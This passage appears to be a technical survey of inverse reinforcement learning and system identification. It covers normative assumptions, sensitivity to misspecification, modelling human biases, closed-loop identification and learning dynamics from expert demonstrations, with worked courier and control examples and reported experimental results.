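Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply them. Requiring β to be positive is one such assumption, and it eliminates the fourth courier. The softmax rule is a much stronger one, so ordinary inverse reinforcement learning escapes the impossibility result by assuming a planner. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, which Armstrong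 and Mindermann take as evidence that people share such assumptions. But agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are true, and a machine that adopted them would inherit any errors people share.

Watching the expert in more tasks helps, up to a point. Suppose we follow the courier through several winters and the courier always knows the true p. With c for the saving from the short road, the log-odds of taking the icy road are

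β × (c − (1 − p)V)

Two winters are enough to find both β and V if we know that c = 3. If we don't know c, we can reverse the signs of β, c and V together without changing the log-odds at any value of p. A courier who dislikes both deliveries and savings, and usually picks the worse option, therefore behaves exactly like one who likes both and usually picks the better option, whatever the winter. We can rule out the first courier only by assuming that couriers want to save money or that they tend to act in their own interests.

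Evidence from inside the decision maker could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calls when its estimate of winning is above 50% or below it. This would show which goal she has, provided the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance. A human brain has no such labels, so we would have to work out what its states represent. Asking Alice is easier, but her answer is also behaviour, and we would have to assume that she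 is honest and knows what she wants.

### Which errors leave the reward usable

In practice, any model of the expert that an observer chooses will be wrong in some respect. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They assume unlimited data and judge the inferred reward by two standards. The weaker requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

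| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Expert always optimal | None | None |
| Softmax over ordinary Q-values | Any, if the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The softmax model is the least sensitive to wrong assumptions about how the expert chooses. If the courier takes the better road most often, for whatever reason, the inferred reward identifies the right road even though the assumed percentages are wrong. This condition fails when a systematic bias leads the expert to choose the worse option most often, as when someone means to save money but spends it nearly every time.

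None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities. The 2022 paper presumed that small errors in these would lead to similar policies, but left the question open. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that this is not guaranteed. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount or the transitions, no upper bound below 0.5 is guaranteed for this distance, and two rewards 0.5 apart are nearly unrelated.

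This happens because a fitted reward can contain large amounts that cancel out. Suppose the observer believes that p = 0.9 and the fitted reward includes an extra 1,000 for getting through the ice and an extra −9,000 for ending up in the ditch. On average these add 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 9,000 = 0 to the icy road's score, so they have no effect on the predicted behaviour. If the true figure is 0.89, they subtract 100, far more than the courier's real advantage of 2. The same can happen with the discount factor. A bonus of 900 for entering a lay-by and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later cancel at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.89 they make the detour look worth 10.

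Whether this happens depends on which of the equally good rewards the learner picks. When the value of a delivery is the only unknown, an observer who believes p = 0.89 instead of 0.9 infers V = 9.1 instead of 10, an error of 9%. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidate rewards for this reason, but warn that the remaining candidates must include the true reward. The danger is therefore greatest when the reward is very flexible and nothing discourages large terms that cancel each other.

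They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, under any behavioural model in which choices vary smoothly with the reward. If V were 29, our careless courier would take the icy road on 51.7% of mornings, and if V were 31, on 48.3%. Observing a hundred mornings can't distinguish these values, since the sampling error is about five percentage points. The two values rank the roads in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum, even though the courier would lose only 0.1 a morning by choosing the wrong road. The distance ignores the overall size of a reward, so reversing a faint preference counts as much as reversing a strong one.

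### Misjudging β

According to the table above, a wrong β is the safest mistake, because it only makes the whole reward larger or smaller. This no longer holds if the observer fixes part of the reward in advance. Suppose the true β is 0.69, the observer assumes 1.39, and the cost saving is fixed at 3. The observer then infers V = 20, as in the third row of the couriers' table. If p later falls to 0.8, the observer predicts that the courier will take the icy road on 20% of mornings, but the courier takes it on 67%. An observer who also estimated the saving could have inferred a saving of 1.5 and V = 5, half their true values, and predicted the actual 67%.

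With little data, the direction of the error matters too. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) introduce a Bayesian method that estimates a probability distribution over Q-values and derives the rewards from it. To test the method's sensitivity to β, they chose four values that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal in small grid worlds. They generated experts at each value and trained learners that assumed each value, repeating the experiment 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. They then compared the probabilities the learner and the expert gave to the truly best action in situations held back from training.

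Slightly underestimating the expert's rationality was generally safer than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, deliberately underestimating it gave the best results, even better than using the true value.

An observer who assumes a high β treats every action as strong evidence. Suppose a delivery is worth either 10 or 40, and the observer initially considers both equally likely. The true value is 10, but the courier happens to take the dry road on the first morning. An observer who assumes the correct β of 0.69 then gives the wrong value of 40 a probability of 77%. One who assumes a β four times too high gives it 99.6%, and one who assumes half the correct β gives it 64%. But the observer with the low β also learns less from the icy mornings, which are more common.

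Exact Bayesian inference with a correct prior and the true β gives the most accurate probabilities on average. The extra benefit of deliberately underestimating β may therefore come from the method's approximations or from the way the experiment scored the learners. All the experts followed the softmax rule, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people make systematic mistakes.

### Limiting the expert's losses instead of explaining them

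Kim and colleagues avoid choosing β by setting a limit on how much the expert loses, but their method then depends entirely on that limit being right. For the courier, a limit of 0.4 a morning put the value of a delivery between 10 and 35. A limit of 0.3 would have given a range of 15 to 33.75, which excludes the true value of 10.

The approach is most useful with several demonstrators who have different weaknesses. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 demonstrators on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal, and 19 of the 20 walk past any given portal. A maximum entropy method treats this as evidence that walking past is worthwhile. The new method instead considers only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit, and picks the one that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy.

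Each inferred reward's score was how far the truly best policy fell short of the highest value achievable under that reward, so 0 is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the new method's average score over 20 random maps improved from 0.389 to 0.043, while the maximum entropy method's score changed little, from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the previous one, until the twentieth knew them all. The new method reached 0.002 and the maximum entropy method 0.330.

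They repeated the idea with a small language model and five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned model rated a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum entropy version averaged 32% across different numbers of demonstrators, below the 50% from rating every answer the same. In all these tests, the researchers created the demonstrators' weaknesses themselves. For real people, they suggest starting with a loose limit and tightening it while checking performance on separate data.

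### Modelling particular biases

Psychologists have documented many systematic errors, and an observer can build them into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work from 2015 by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences and biases together. The biases included short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first moments of delay and more slowly after that. (They also considered people with false beliefs, whose errors belong to the believed dynamics.)

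Suppose a reward r that is d minutes away feels worth r / (1 + d). A walker values a salad at 12 and a doughnut at 6. The salad bar is six minutes away, and the route passes a doughnut shop after four minutes. Another doughnut shop is three minutes away in the opposite direction. At the start, the salad feels worth 12/7 = 1.7, the nearer doughnut 1.5 and the farther one 1.2, so the walker sets off for the salad. Outside the doughnut shop on the way, the doughnut feels worth 6 and the salad, still two minutes away, only 4, so the walker goes in.

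An observer who assumes the softmax rule with an ordinary discount will count each such visit as evidence that the walker prefers doughnuts, and more visits will make the error worse. But someone who had wanted a doughnut from the start would have gone to the nearer shop. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting can recognise that the walker gave in to temptation and infer that the walker values the salad more. This works only for biases that the observer's model includes, and the observer still has to decide that the plan made at the start expresses what the walker really wants.

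A bias can even make a person's goals easier to infer. With p = 0.9, a perfectly consistent courier who values a delivery at V, somewhere between 0 and 20, always takes the icy road, so we learn nothing from the choice about where in that range V lies. Another courier exaggerates small risks and treats the 10% chance of the ditch as if it were 30%. This courier takes the icy road only if 0.3V is less than 3, so we can tell from a single morning's choice whether V is above or below 10. If we didn't know about the exaggeration and saw this courier take the dry road, we would conclude that V was at least 30. In 2021 Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found both effects in simulations, by altering the Bellman equation to represent different kinds of irrationality. An observer who modelled the bias correctly could learn more about the reward from a biased person than from a rational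 one, but treating the same biased person as merely noisy could be worse than making no inference at all.

Instead of listing biases, an observer can learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using a neural network as the planner and testing it on simulated people with known biases. Such a method still needs a normative assumption, and they tested two. In one version, the observer knows the reward in some tasks, so the network can learn from those tasks how the person plans. In the other, the network starts close to noisy rationality and then adjusts to the person's behaviour. Learning the planner could give more accurate rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network reduced accuracy by more than this gain.

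A newer method learns only one feature of the planner, how far ahead a person looks. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) started from AIRL, the 2018 relative of GAIL that learns a reward and a potential separately. They trained several policies on one shared reward, each of which adds up rewards explicitly over a different number of steps. A second network sets the weight of each policy in the current state. They tested the method on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway, and measured how often each model's most likely action matched the person's in held-out episodes.

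| Model | Road crossing | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth for everyone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths, changing with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

In the crossing task, most of the improvement came from the single-depth model, which limits the planning horizon and also drops AIRL's potential. Letting the depth change with the state added another three percentage points in that task and about four on the motorway. Behavioural cloning still predicted best, as expected, because it is trained directly on the actions.

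The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions did. They correlated with the rewards from standard AIRL at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the motorway, close to the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. So in these two tasks, a better planner mainly improved the account of how people acted on their goals.

It is less clear that the method measures foresight. Each policy learns an estimate of the value beyond its horizon, so even the shallowest one takes some account of the distant future. Nobody measured how far ahead the participants actually looked. The link to personality was also inconsistent. After controlling for task scores, people who described themselves as more impulsive shifted to deeper planning near other vehicles on the motorway (a correlation of 0.42). In the crossing task they shifted to shallower planning, but that correlation was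 weaker (−0.25) and could be chance.

### When the record leaves something out

An expert can also look irrational because the observer sees less than the expert did. Suppose doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard method will infer that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They instead assume that the doctors chose almost perfectly, and ask how much unrecorded information the doctors would have needed to do so.

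Their method first fits an ordinary reward to the recorded information. It then freezes that reward and adds an adjustment for each patient's record, just large enough to make the doctor's actions look optimal. A penalty keeps the adjustments small and confines them to the situations where they are needed. Their average size measures how much information may be missing.

The measure gave sensible results when the researchers knew what was missing. In a simulated navigation task, a hidden instruction told the expert whether to turn left or right at a junction. The ordinary reward predicted 67.9% of the actions near the junction, and the adjusted reward predicted 99.6%, with an average adjustment of 1.2. When the researchers added a second junction governed by the same instruction, the average adjustment was almost the same, at 1.1. When the second junction had its own independent instruction,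 the average adjustment rose to 2.7.

They then hid different amounts of information in a cancer-treatment simulator and in real intensive-care records of how doctors treated low blood pressure.

| Data | Information the learner could see | Actions matched, ordinary reward | Actions matched, adjusted reward | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
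| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Everything recorded | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Adding measurements that were barely informative about the doctors' decisions hardly changed the adjustment, while adding useful ones more than halved it. The rise in matched actions is weaker evidence, because the method fits each adjustment to the same actions that it then explains. The adjustment of 5.63 that remains with the full intensive-care record could reflect things the doctors saw at the bedside that nobody recorded. It could equally reflect disagreements among doctors or mistakes they made, since the method treats every departure from the ordinary reward as missing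 information.

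## Identifying the environment's dynamics from demonstrations

Every method for inferring a reward so far has needed transition probabilities. System identification estimates them from the record of what followed each action. Åström and Eykhoff (1970), in *System Identification*, adopt a definition by Lotfi Zadeh in which the engineer specifies a class of candidate models, a class of input signals and a criterion for when a model is equivalent to the system. With demonstrations, the expert has already chosen the inputs to complete a task rather than to identify the system.

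Estimating the dynamics doesn't require a model of what the expert wanted or how well the expert chose, but the demonstrations must include enough variety to reveal each action's effect.

### Counting and regression

When there are finitely many states, the observer can count. If N(s, a, s′) is the number of times that action a in state s led to s′, the estimate is

P̂(s′ | s, a) = (N(s, a, s′) + δ) / Σ (N(s, a, s″) + δ)

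where the sum runs over all possible next states s″, and δ is a small number that prevents probabilities of exactly zero. The courier's 56 arrivals on 80 icy mornings gave an estimate of 0.7, which has a standard error of 0.05. A courier who always takes the dry road gives no information about the ice. With arrival and the ditch as the only two outcomes, the formula returns 0.5 for each, whatever the road is like.

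For continuous states, regression replaces counting. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, use models of the form

x′ = Aφ(x) + Bu + noise

where x is a list of quantities such as positions and speeds, u is the list of controls, and φ(x) is a fixed set of functions of the state. These functions can be curved, so the model can include air resistance that grows with the square of speed. The unknown matrices A and B still enter linearly, and least squares finds them. A neural network can replace the whole right-hand side if nobody knows which functions to include.

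### When feedback hides the effect of the controls

Take a system with a single state x, the deviation from some target, and a single control u:

x′ = 1.2x + u

Without control, the deviation x grows by 20% a step. The expert applies u = −0.7x, so the recorded deviations follow x′ = 0.5x. On this data, the model x′ = ax + bu predicts x′ = (a − 0.7b)x, so every pair (a, b) with a − 0.7b = 0.5 fits perfectly. Longer recordings or random gusts that disturb x don't help distinguish these pairs, because u is always exactly −0.7x.

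Problems arise when someone plans with the fitted model. Suppose the planner uses the control u = −kx and sets k = a/b, which would, according to the fitted model, remove the deviation in one step. The real deviation is then multiplied by 1.2 − k.

| Fitted model (a, b) | Prediction under the expert's control | Planner's gain | What really happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1) | 0.5x | 1.2 | Deviation vanishes |
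| (0.85, 0.5) | 0.5x | 1.7 | Deviation halves and changes sign |
| (0.64, 0.2) | 0.5x | 3.2 | Deviation doubles and changes sign |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5x | None | Deviation grows by 20% |

In the last model, control has no effect and the system settles by itself, so a planner that penalizes control at all does nothing. In the third model, control has a weak effect and the planner applies far too much of it.

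Many regression programs penalise large coefficients as a precaution, which makes matters worse here. Among models that fit equally well, a slight penalty selects the one with coefficients closest to zero, a = 0.34 and b = −0.23. This gives the wrong sign for b, the control's coefficient, so the planner pushes in the direction of the deviation, and the real deviation grows 2.6-fold at each step.

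The second model's control effect is half as large as the real one, yet its controller shrinks deviations as well as the expert's. Åström and Eykhoff argue that a model meant for control should be judged by the performance of the controller designed from it. By that standard, the second model is useful and the third is dangerous, although we can't distinguish them from the record.

Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, analyse the same kind of system and point out that knowing the expert's gain does not help, because it is already visible in the record. They also warn against methods that ignore the order of cause and effect. A method that only relates x and u at the same moment would give x = −1.43u, which is the inverse of the expert's rule.

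### Variation that does not follow from the state

Suppose the expert adds a small random push e to each action, so that u = −0.7x + e. The real system responds with x′ = 0.5x + e, while a candidate model with a − 0.7b = 0.5 predicts x′ = 0.5x + be. The two match for every e only if b = 1, which gives a = 1.2.

After n steps, the standard error of b is roughly the standard deviation of the random disturbances divided by the product of √n and the standard deviation of the added pushes. If these standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, then 400 steps give a standard error of 0.1, and the pushes raise the variance of the deviation by 25%. Pushes with a standard deviation of 0.1 raise it by only 1%, but the same precision then takes 10,000 steps. *Identification and the information matrix*, by Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues, describes research on designing experiments that reach a given accuracy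 while limiting both their duration and the disturbance they cause.

The noise injection used to improve clones also supplies this variation, as long as someone records both the action the expert intended and the one the machine carried out. Switching off the expert's feedback would also remove the ambiguity, but the deviation would grow without limit. Gustavsson and colleagues note that safety and production requirements often rule this out, and that feedback doesn't necessarily make the estimates less accurate. The best experiment may even require feedback.

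Added pushes are only one source of variation. If a second expert uses a gain of 1, the record shows x′ = 0.2x, and the two equations

a − 0.7b = 0.5

a − b = 0.2

have the single solution a = 1.2 and b = 1. Separating the courier's cost saving from the value of a delivery took one expert in two environments. Here the learner needs one environment and two ways of acting in it. Independent knowledge of a would also be enough, since b would then be the only unknown.

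A more complicated expert can also help. Suppose the expert reacts late and plays −0.5 times the previous deviation. The current deviation no longer determines the action, so the original model has a unique fit. But if the learner also allows the previous deviation to affect the next one directly, the ambiguity returns, because a delayed push and a delayed natural effect look the same. Identification therefore depends on how complicated the expert is compared with the candidate models. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) derives exact conditions for experts that follow a fixed linear rule without noise or outside signals. Gevers and colleagues work out how much outside variation can make up for a controller that is too simple. Gustavsson and colleagues show that the recorded data can't confirm the system's complexity,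 so in practice the learner has to know it beforehand.

Variation in the action can also mislead, if it comes from something the expert saw and the recorder missed. Suppose a pilot sees each gust w coming and cancels half of it:

u = −0.7x − 0.5w, so x′ = 1.2x + u + w = 0.5x + 0.5w

In the record, every extra push to the left comes with extra movement to the right. The model x′ = −0.2x − u fits this record perfectly, again with the wrong sign for the control. Models fitted to hospital records can have the same error, because doctors treat patients more aggressively when they see signs of danger that nobody writes down.

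Random pushes chosen by someone other than the pilot solve this problem. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) develops this method for linear systems, including unstable ones. It splits the recorded action into an unknown feedback part and a known injected part, and uses the injected part as an instrumental variable. In the pilot's case, the learner multiplies each injected push c by the next deviation and by the total action, averages each product, and divides the first average by the second. The gusts average out because they are unrelated to c, so the ratio approaches the true b = 1.

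Noise in the measurements can cause a related bias, because the expert reacts to it. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that fitting recorded actions to outcomes directly can then require a correct model of the noise. It instead fits the path from an outside signal to the final output, which removes the bias for linear systems and reduces it for nonlinear ones. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also starts from an outside signal, then uses the known controller to infer the system. This approach suits a factory with a programmed controller better than a human expert whose decision rule is unknown.

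### Modelling, planning and testing

A learner that can act in the real environment can produce the missing variation itself. Abbeel and Ng propose a loop for tasks with a known reward:

1. Record a teacher performing the task and measure the average reward.
2. Fit a model of the dynamics to all the data so far.
3. Find a policy that is nearly optimal in that model.
4. Run the policy on the real system and record what happens.
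5. If it does about as well as the teacher, stop. Otherwise, add the new data and go back to step 2.

Suppose the learner fits (0.64, 0.2) to the expert's record and tries a gain of 3.2. The deviation doubles and changes sign at each step, so a − 3.2b = −2. Combined with a − 0.7b = 0.5, this gives a = 1.2 and b = 1, so one failed test is enough to identify the dynamics. If the learner had started with (0.85, 0.5), the first test would have shrunk deviations as fast as the expert does. With a reward that penalises only deviations, the loop would stop there with the wrong model.

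The guarantee rests on a result called the simulation lemma. Let a task last H steps, with a reward between 0 and R_max at each. Suppose the model's transition probabilities are within ε of the true ones on a set of states and actions, and a policy leaves that set with probability at most η. Then the policy's total reward in the model differs from its real total by at most

H²εR_max + ηHR_max

With H = 10, R_max = 1, ε = 0.001 and η = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.2, out of a possible total of about 10, though the model may be very inaccurate everywhere else.

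After enough demonstrations, the model predicts the teacher's total reward accurately. The planner could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the policy it does choose must have at least as high a predicted reward. If that policy does much worse than the teacher's in reality, the model's prediction for it was too high, and by the lemma the policy must have visited states and actions where the model is inaccurate. The failed test therefore provides data on those states and actions. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate on the states and actions that the chosen policies visit.

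Abbeel and Ng prove that, with high probability, the loop ends with a policy nearly as good as the teacher's, and that the number of rounds and demonstrations grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Their explicit bound is far too large to be useful for planning an experiment. For ten states, three actions, ten steps and a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum reward, it is about 26 trillion demonstrations for 95% confidence. Even bad demonstrations are enough if they pass through the states that a good policy would use.

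The loop omits the separate exploration phase of earlier algorithms, which deliberately visited unfamiliar states. Such visits can crash an autonomous helicopter, the system Abbeel and Ng worked with. Their first crash happened while a human pilot was exploring by moving the sticks through their extreme ranges, until the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. None of the dozens of policies they had computed from models ever moved the helicopter so violently. This is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In the one-dimensional example, a gain of 3.2 turns a deviation of 1 cm into one of 10 m within ten steps.

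*Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control* describes applying the approach to helicopter flight. The team fitted a model to a human pilot's flights and then improved it with data from autonomous flights. They also combined several imperfect demonstrations of each manoeuvre into an idealised flight path and refined the model along that path. This makes the model most accurate where the controller needs it, in line with the simulation lemma. The resulting controllers performed flips, rolls and loops, and landed the helicopter without engine power.

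In *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a blog post about the 2005 loop, the machine learning researcher John Langford worried that errors from steps 2 and 3 could combine, because the planner finds an approximate policy for an approximate model. He asked whether the two steps could be merged.

### When every candidate model is wrong

Abbeel and Ng's proof assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right, which is rarely true for real machines. Suppose a push of 1 moves a system by 1, but a push of 4 moves it by only 2 because the motor is near its limit. If the expert used only small pushes, a linear model that predicts movement as b times the push will have b = 1 and overpredict the movement from large pushes. Adding an equal number of large pushes changes the least-squares estimate of b to 0.53, which is too low for small pushes. More data can't remove the error,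 because no single value of b fits both push sizes.

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) extends the idea behind DAgger from policies to models. In each round, half of the new data comes from a fixed source, such as an expert's runs with some added variation, and half comes from running the current policy. The learner fits a model to all the data so far and plans with it to get the next policy. The fixed source keeps the model accurate for good behaviour the learner hasn't discovered yet, while the learner's own runs expose the model's errors in situations that the current policy leads to.

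The guarantee no longer requires a perfect model. If some candidate model predicts well on the data collected over all the rounds, and the planner plans well, then at least one of the policies performs nearly as well as any policy whose situations the fixed source covers well. The corresponding bound for a model fitted once to a fixed record also depends on whether the record covers the situations that the learned policy will reach. In the one-dimensional example, the record contains none of the large pushes that a gain of 3.2 requires.

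Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and to fly a "nose-in funnel", a fast sideways circle with the nose pointing at the centre. Collecting data in rounds generally led to better flying than fitting a model to a batch collected in advance. But if even the best model in the class predicts poorly in the situations that matter, the bound is too loose to be useful, and a richer class of models is needed.

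### Using the expert's competence as evidence

A hospital can't test a half-trained policy on patients, and its records contain few examples of treatments that doctors consider bad. This scarcity is informative if the doctors are competent, and Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use it in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* to estimate the true dynamics when the reward is known.

They assume that the expert takes only actions whose Q-values are within ε of the best one, and that all other actions are at least ε worse than any of these. The estimated dynamics must then satisfy two kinds of inequality in every recorded state:

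Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) ≥ ε, if the expert took a but never a′

|Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)| ≤ ε, if the expert took both

For the courier, with a delivery worth 10, the icy road's advantage is 10p − 7. With ε = 2, the choices alone limit the chance of getting through:

| Roads in the record | What it implies about p |
|---|---|
| Only the icy road | At least 0.9 |
| Both roads | Between 0.5 and 0.9 |
| Only the dry road | At most 0.5 |

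The last row gives information about a road that nobody drove. This inference is valid only if the courier knows the state of the ice, since the choices of a mistaken courier would reveal the courier's beliefs instead.

The method, called Inverse Transition Learning, combines these limits with the transition counts. If the courier used both roads and the van got through on all five icy mornings, the counts suggest p = 1, and the method moves this to 0.9, the nearest permitted value. In larger problems each Q-value depends on the transition probabilities of many states, which makes the inequalities awkward to solve together. The algorithm therefore works in rounds:

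1. Estimate the dynamics from counts.
2. Compute the value of every state under the current estimate.
3. Hold those values fixed and find the dynamics closest to the counts that satisfy the inequalities.
4. Recompute the values. If any inequality now fails, add the new versions to the list and repeat.

With the values fixed, the inequalities are linear, and step 3 is a standard problem that software solves quickly and without getting stuck in a poor solution.

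The answer depends on both ε and the reward. Our courier's true p is 0.9, but setting ε = 1 would restrict p to between 0.6 and 0.8. If the observer mistakenly valued the delivery at 5, with ε = 2, p would also be capped at 0.8. A short record can mislead as well. If the courier takes the icy road on 80% of mornings, there is a 33% chance that it takes that road on all five recorded mornings, and the method would then treat the dry road as a bad option.

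#### A range of possible dynamics

Many different dynamics can satisfy the inequalities. The Bayesian version starts with the usual probability distribution over dynamics given the counts, then discards any dynamics that violate the inequalities. If every value of p is equally likely at first and the courier takes only the dry road, the resulting distribution over p is uniform between 0 and 0.5.

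This spread shows when a plan for a new task is safe. For a parcel worth 3, the icy road is better at any p above zero, so uncertainty about p doesn't affect the choice. For a parcel worth 5, the icy road is better only if p exceeds 0.4, and the probability of that is now 20%. Benac and colleagues summarise this kind of uncertainty by drawing pairs of models and calculating how much value one would lose by planning with the wrong one. In their experiments, plans tended to perform worse on tasks with a larger expected loss.

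The samples are hard to draw because nearly all those taken from the original distribution violated the constraints and had to be discarded. The paper's sampler instead moves through the space of possible dynamics and bounces off the constraint boundaries, which reduced the share of rejected samples to between 20% and 60%.

#### Gridworld and hypotension results

Benac and colleagues first tested their method on a five-by-five grid, where moves succeed 80% of the time and some squares carry a penalty, and on ten worlds with random transitions. In both, they compared it with plain counts and with Herman and colleagues' likelihood, which assumes a softmax expert and was given the reward here. The table shows how often the policy planned from each model picked a near-optimal action, first for the original reward and then for a changed one. The distance from the true dynamics is the sum of the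 errors in the transition probabilities, so lower is better.

| Test | Counts | Softmax likelihood | Inverse Transition Learning | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, original reward | 37% | 65% | 65% | 78% |
| Grid, changed reward | 39% | 50% | 51% | 64% |
| Grid, distance from true dynamics | 141 | 138 | 137 | 159 |
| Random worlds, original reward | 43% | 54% | 76% | 75% |
| Random worlds, changed reward | 46% | 46% | 50% | 38% |
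| Random worlds, distance from true dynamics | 111 | 111 | 102 | 123 |

On the grid, Inverse Transition Learning raised the share of good actions from 37% to 65% but brought the estimated dynamics only 3% closer to the true dynamics. The inequalities mostly correct the ranking of actions under the known reward, and a model can produce the right ranking while being wrong about where each action leads. This would also explain why the gains shrink when the reward changes. In the random worlds, the Bayesian version did worse than plain counts after the reward changed.

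Speed is a clearer advantage. On the grid, the basic method took 0.3 seconds and the softmax likelihood nearly two minutes, though the Bayesian version took four hours. Benac and colleagues also stress that their method does better in the worst cases. In the worst 1% of grid datasets, it achieved a value of 104 and the softmax likelihood 56, but there were only 100 datasets, so these figures come from a single one. Over the worst 5%, the values were 110 and 109. The simulated experts also chose actions exactly as the new method assumes, which puts the softmax model at a disadvantage.

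The hospital test used 1,684 intensive-care stays of patients with hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure). The researchers sorted patients into 36 states by oxygen, blood pressure, alertness and kidney function. The four actions were no treatment, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, intravenous fluid, and both together. The researchers wrote the reward themselves, subtracting ten points for each step of deterioration in oxygen, blood pressure or kidney function. They counted a treatment as acceptable in a state if clinicians had used it there at least 5% of the time.

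| Recommendation is one the clinicians commonly used | Counts | Softmax likelihood | Inverse Transition Learning | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 52% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward without oxygen | 58% | 68% | 97% | 90% |

The 100% is by design, because the inequalities force the model's best action to be one that clinicians commonly used. Agreement with their single most common treatment, a stricter measure, rose from 33% with counts to 51%. Neither figure measures whether patients would do better or whether the model predicts their response correctly. In one state where clinicians never gave fluid alone, the method's predictions for fluid remained close to uniform. The softmax method put all its probability on a single outcome, which is implausible for a treatment nobody had tried there.

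### Estimating the reward and dynamics together

Herman and colleagues tackle the harder case in which the reward is unknown as well. They look for the reward and dynamics that maximise

Σ [ log π(a | s) + log P(s′ | s, a) ]

over all recorded steps. The second term alone would give the transition counts. The first depends on the reward and the believed dynamics. If the expert knows the true dynamics, both terms contain the same probabilities, and a choice can correct an estimate that the counts leave uncertain. The algorithm starts from the counts, solves the soft Bellman equations, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the expert's choices, and adjusts everything at once.

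How much the choices help depends on how freely the reward can vary. Suppose the courier takes the icy road on 80% of mornings and, on the ten icy mornings in the record, gets through seven times. Even with β and the road costs known, the choices fix only the product (1 − p)V. The joint estimate therefore keeps p = 0.7 from the counts and sets V to match, so the choices add nothing to the estimate of the dynamics. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out more generally that, without some restriction, such a method can't separate a truly high reward from falsely optimistic dynamics. It addresses this by including prior information about the dynamics.

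Observing several decisions that depend on the same reward can also resolve the ambiguity. If the courier must sometimes choose between the dry road and staying at home, that choice depends on V but not on the ice, so it determines V. The 80% then determines p.

Herman and colleagues' experiment relied on this kind of sharing. A simulated traveller crossed a landscape taken from a satellite image. Moves succeeded with probability 0.8 in the open and 0.3 in the forest, so a short cut through the trees was risky. The reward had only two unknown weights, one for the brightness of the ground and one for the goal. All forest squares shared one set of transition probabilities and all open squares another, with 45 parameters in total. A detour around one wood therefore gave information about every other wood on the map.

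The joint method needed far fewer demonstrations than maximum causal entropy with dynamics estimated from counts. It estimated the transition probabilities more accurately, and its reward and dynamics together better predicted the traveller's behaviour on a second satellite image. The expert was simulated, followed the assumed softmax rule, and knew the true dynamics.

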